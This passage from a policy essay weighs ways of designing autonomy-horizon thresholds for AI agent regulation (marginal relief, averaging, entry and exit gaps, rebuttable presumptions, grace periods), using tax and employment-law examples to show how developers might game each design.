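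No one in this debate claims that a particular number is special. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, comment that choosing a speed limit of 65 miles an hour over 66 is inherently arbitrary, yet governments set speed limits anyway. The final California report also says that most risks vary continuously while thresholds do not, and it calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary.

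Arnold and Bernardo, writing on the Institute for Law & AI's website, worry more about upkeep because they expect any threshold to go out of date. They want regular reviews, a competent body to make the changes and a purpose clause that limits how far that body can extend the law. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed its threshold to be adjusted only for inflation. The final report adds that regulators should be able to replace the measure itself, which matters for time horizons because the current test suites can hardly measure the best agents.

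### Marginal relief

A legislature that keeps a single threshold can still shrink the jump or make it harder to avoid. Marginal relief shrinks the jump by reducing the burden just above the threshold and letting it rise gradually to the full level. Since April 2023, British companies have paid 19 percent tax if their profits are at most 50,000 pounds and 25 percent on all their profits if these exceed 250,000. Without relief, the 25 percent rate would start just above 50,000 pounds, and a company whose profits rose from 50,000 to 50,001 pounds would owe about 3,000 pounds more. The relief subtracts 1.5 percent of the difference between the company's profits and 250,000 pounds, which at that point is also about 3,000 pounds. Between the two limits, the company pays 26.5 pence in tax on each extra pound of profit.

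India's income tax has a much steeper version. Under the default schedule for the year from April 2025, a resident with a taxable income of 1.2 million rupees owed nothing, and one with 1.21 million would have owed 61,500 rupees at the ordinary rates. The relief caps the tax at the amount of income above 1.2 million, here 10,000 rupees. Nobody loses by earning more, but until the relief runs out at about 1.27 million rupees, taxpayers keep nothing from each extra rupee, so they have little reason to earn it.

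An AI law could cap the cost of duties at 1.5 million dollars for each hour above 8, so that the full 12 million applied from 16 hours. The developer in the example would keep half a million dollars of each extra hour's value, so it would have no reason to stop at the threshold. But every developer between 8 and 16 hours would gain by understating its score a little, as on any sliding scale. Developers could also split a product into several agents and claim relief for each. Britain guards against similar splitting by dividing the 50,000 and 250,000 pound limits among companies under common control.

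### Averaging over time

Averaging removes most of the benefit of a brief dip below a threshold. The US Affordable Care Act requires employers that averaged at least 50 full-time workers over the previous calendar year, counting part-time workers as fractions, to offer health insurance or risk a penalty. An employer that had 52 workers but cut the number to 40 every December would still average 51. The Federal Reserve's proposal to average banks' data relies on the same effect.

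Averaging works badly when the measure grows quickly. If an agent's horizon doubles every 3.6 months, its average over the past year is only about 39 percent of its latest value. An agent with a 20-hour horizon would average 7.8 hours and escape the duties. Averaging is better suited to records of use, such as the share of consequential actions that people reviewed during the year. A developer could still offset months of unsupervised work with months of heavy review, so the law might also need to set a monthly minimum for review.

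### Separate entry and exit thresholds

British businesses must register for VAT when their 12-month taxable turnover exceeds 90,000 pounds, but they may cancel their registration only if they expect turnover to fall below 88,000. The gap stops businesses from moving in and out of the system with every small change in sales.

A gap of 2 percent would do almost nothing for AI agents, whose scores vary by far more than that. Suppose an agent has a true horizon of exactly 8 hours, is already subject to the full duties and takes a new test each year. With a single threshold at 8 hours, it has a 50 percent chance of escaping those duties at the next test. If it had to score below 6 hours to escape them, the chance would be about 20 percent. This wider gap therefore gives developers less reason to pay for repeated tests or weaken an agent for test day.

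However, it also makes crossing the threshold harder to reverse, so some developers may be more determined to stay below 8 hours. The developers of two agents that both score 7 hours could have different duties because one agent once scored 9. That agent's developer could then escape the extra duties by relaunching it as a new product, unless the law treated a successor as the same agent.

### Rebuttable presumptions

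A rebuttable presumption treats a measure as strong evidence but lets the regulated party respond with other evidence. The EU AI Act does this with training compute, and the EU's Digital Markets Act does it with the size of online platforms. The Digital Markets Act presumes that a sufficiently large company is a "gatekeeper", which has special duties, if one of its services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. In September 2023 the European Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not gatekeeper services, although they met the thresholds. ByteDance made a similar argument about TikTok and lost. The Commission can also designate a company that falls below the thresholds, after an investigation.

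A score just below the threshold is less valuable if some developers above it can be exempted and some below it can be given the full duties. Suppose a developer above 8 hours can spend 1 million dollars on a rebuttal that succeeds one time in four. Its expected burden is 1 + 0.75 × 12 = 10 million dollars a year. If the regulator imposes the full duties on 30 percent of the agents just below 8 hours, their developers expect to pay 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 million. The jump in expected burden at the threshold falls from 12 million to 6.4 million, and the range in which developers hold agents back shrinks from 6 hours to 3.2 hours.

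The developers would then compete over the supporting evidence. In this example, every developer above the threshold would attempt a rebuttal, because it costs $1 million and saves $3 million on average. Large companies can also afford more studies and better lawyers. Having the regulator choose the evaluator, at the developer's expense, would reduce that advantage.

### Transition periods

In 2019 France changed many of the employment thresholds that had discouraged firms from growing, including several at 50 workers. Many duties now begin only after a firm has been at or above the threshold for five consecutive calendar years. If its average workforce falls below the threshold in any year, the count starts again.

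Delaying the duties makes crossing the threshold cheaper. If an agent stays on the market for two years and its duties begin after one, they cost an average of 6 million dollars a year instead of 12 million, and the held-back range shrinks from 6 hours to 3. A delay would help most with losses like those Jysmä and colleagues found in Finland, where firms put off growing year after year.

But developers can restart the grace period. A French firm with 55 workers could cut its average to 49 in the fifth year and gain up to five more years without the duties. An AI developer could retire an agent after 11 months and release a successor with its own year of grace. The period would therefore have to apply to the developer rather than to each agent, and run only once.

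The bigger problem for AI is how quickly autonomy can grow. At one doubling every 3.6 months, an agent that crossed 8 hours would reach about 80 hours by the end of a year's grace, so the safety tests would be done long after the risk appeared. A legislature could instead require the tests at once and allow a few months for duties that mainly involve paperwork, such as writing and publishing a safety framework.
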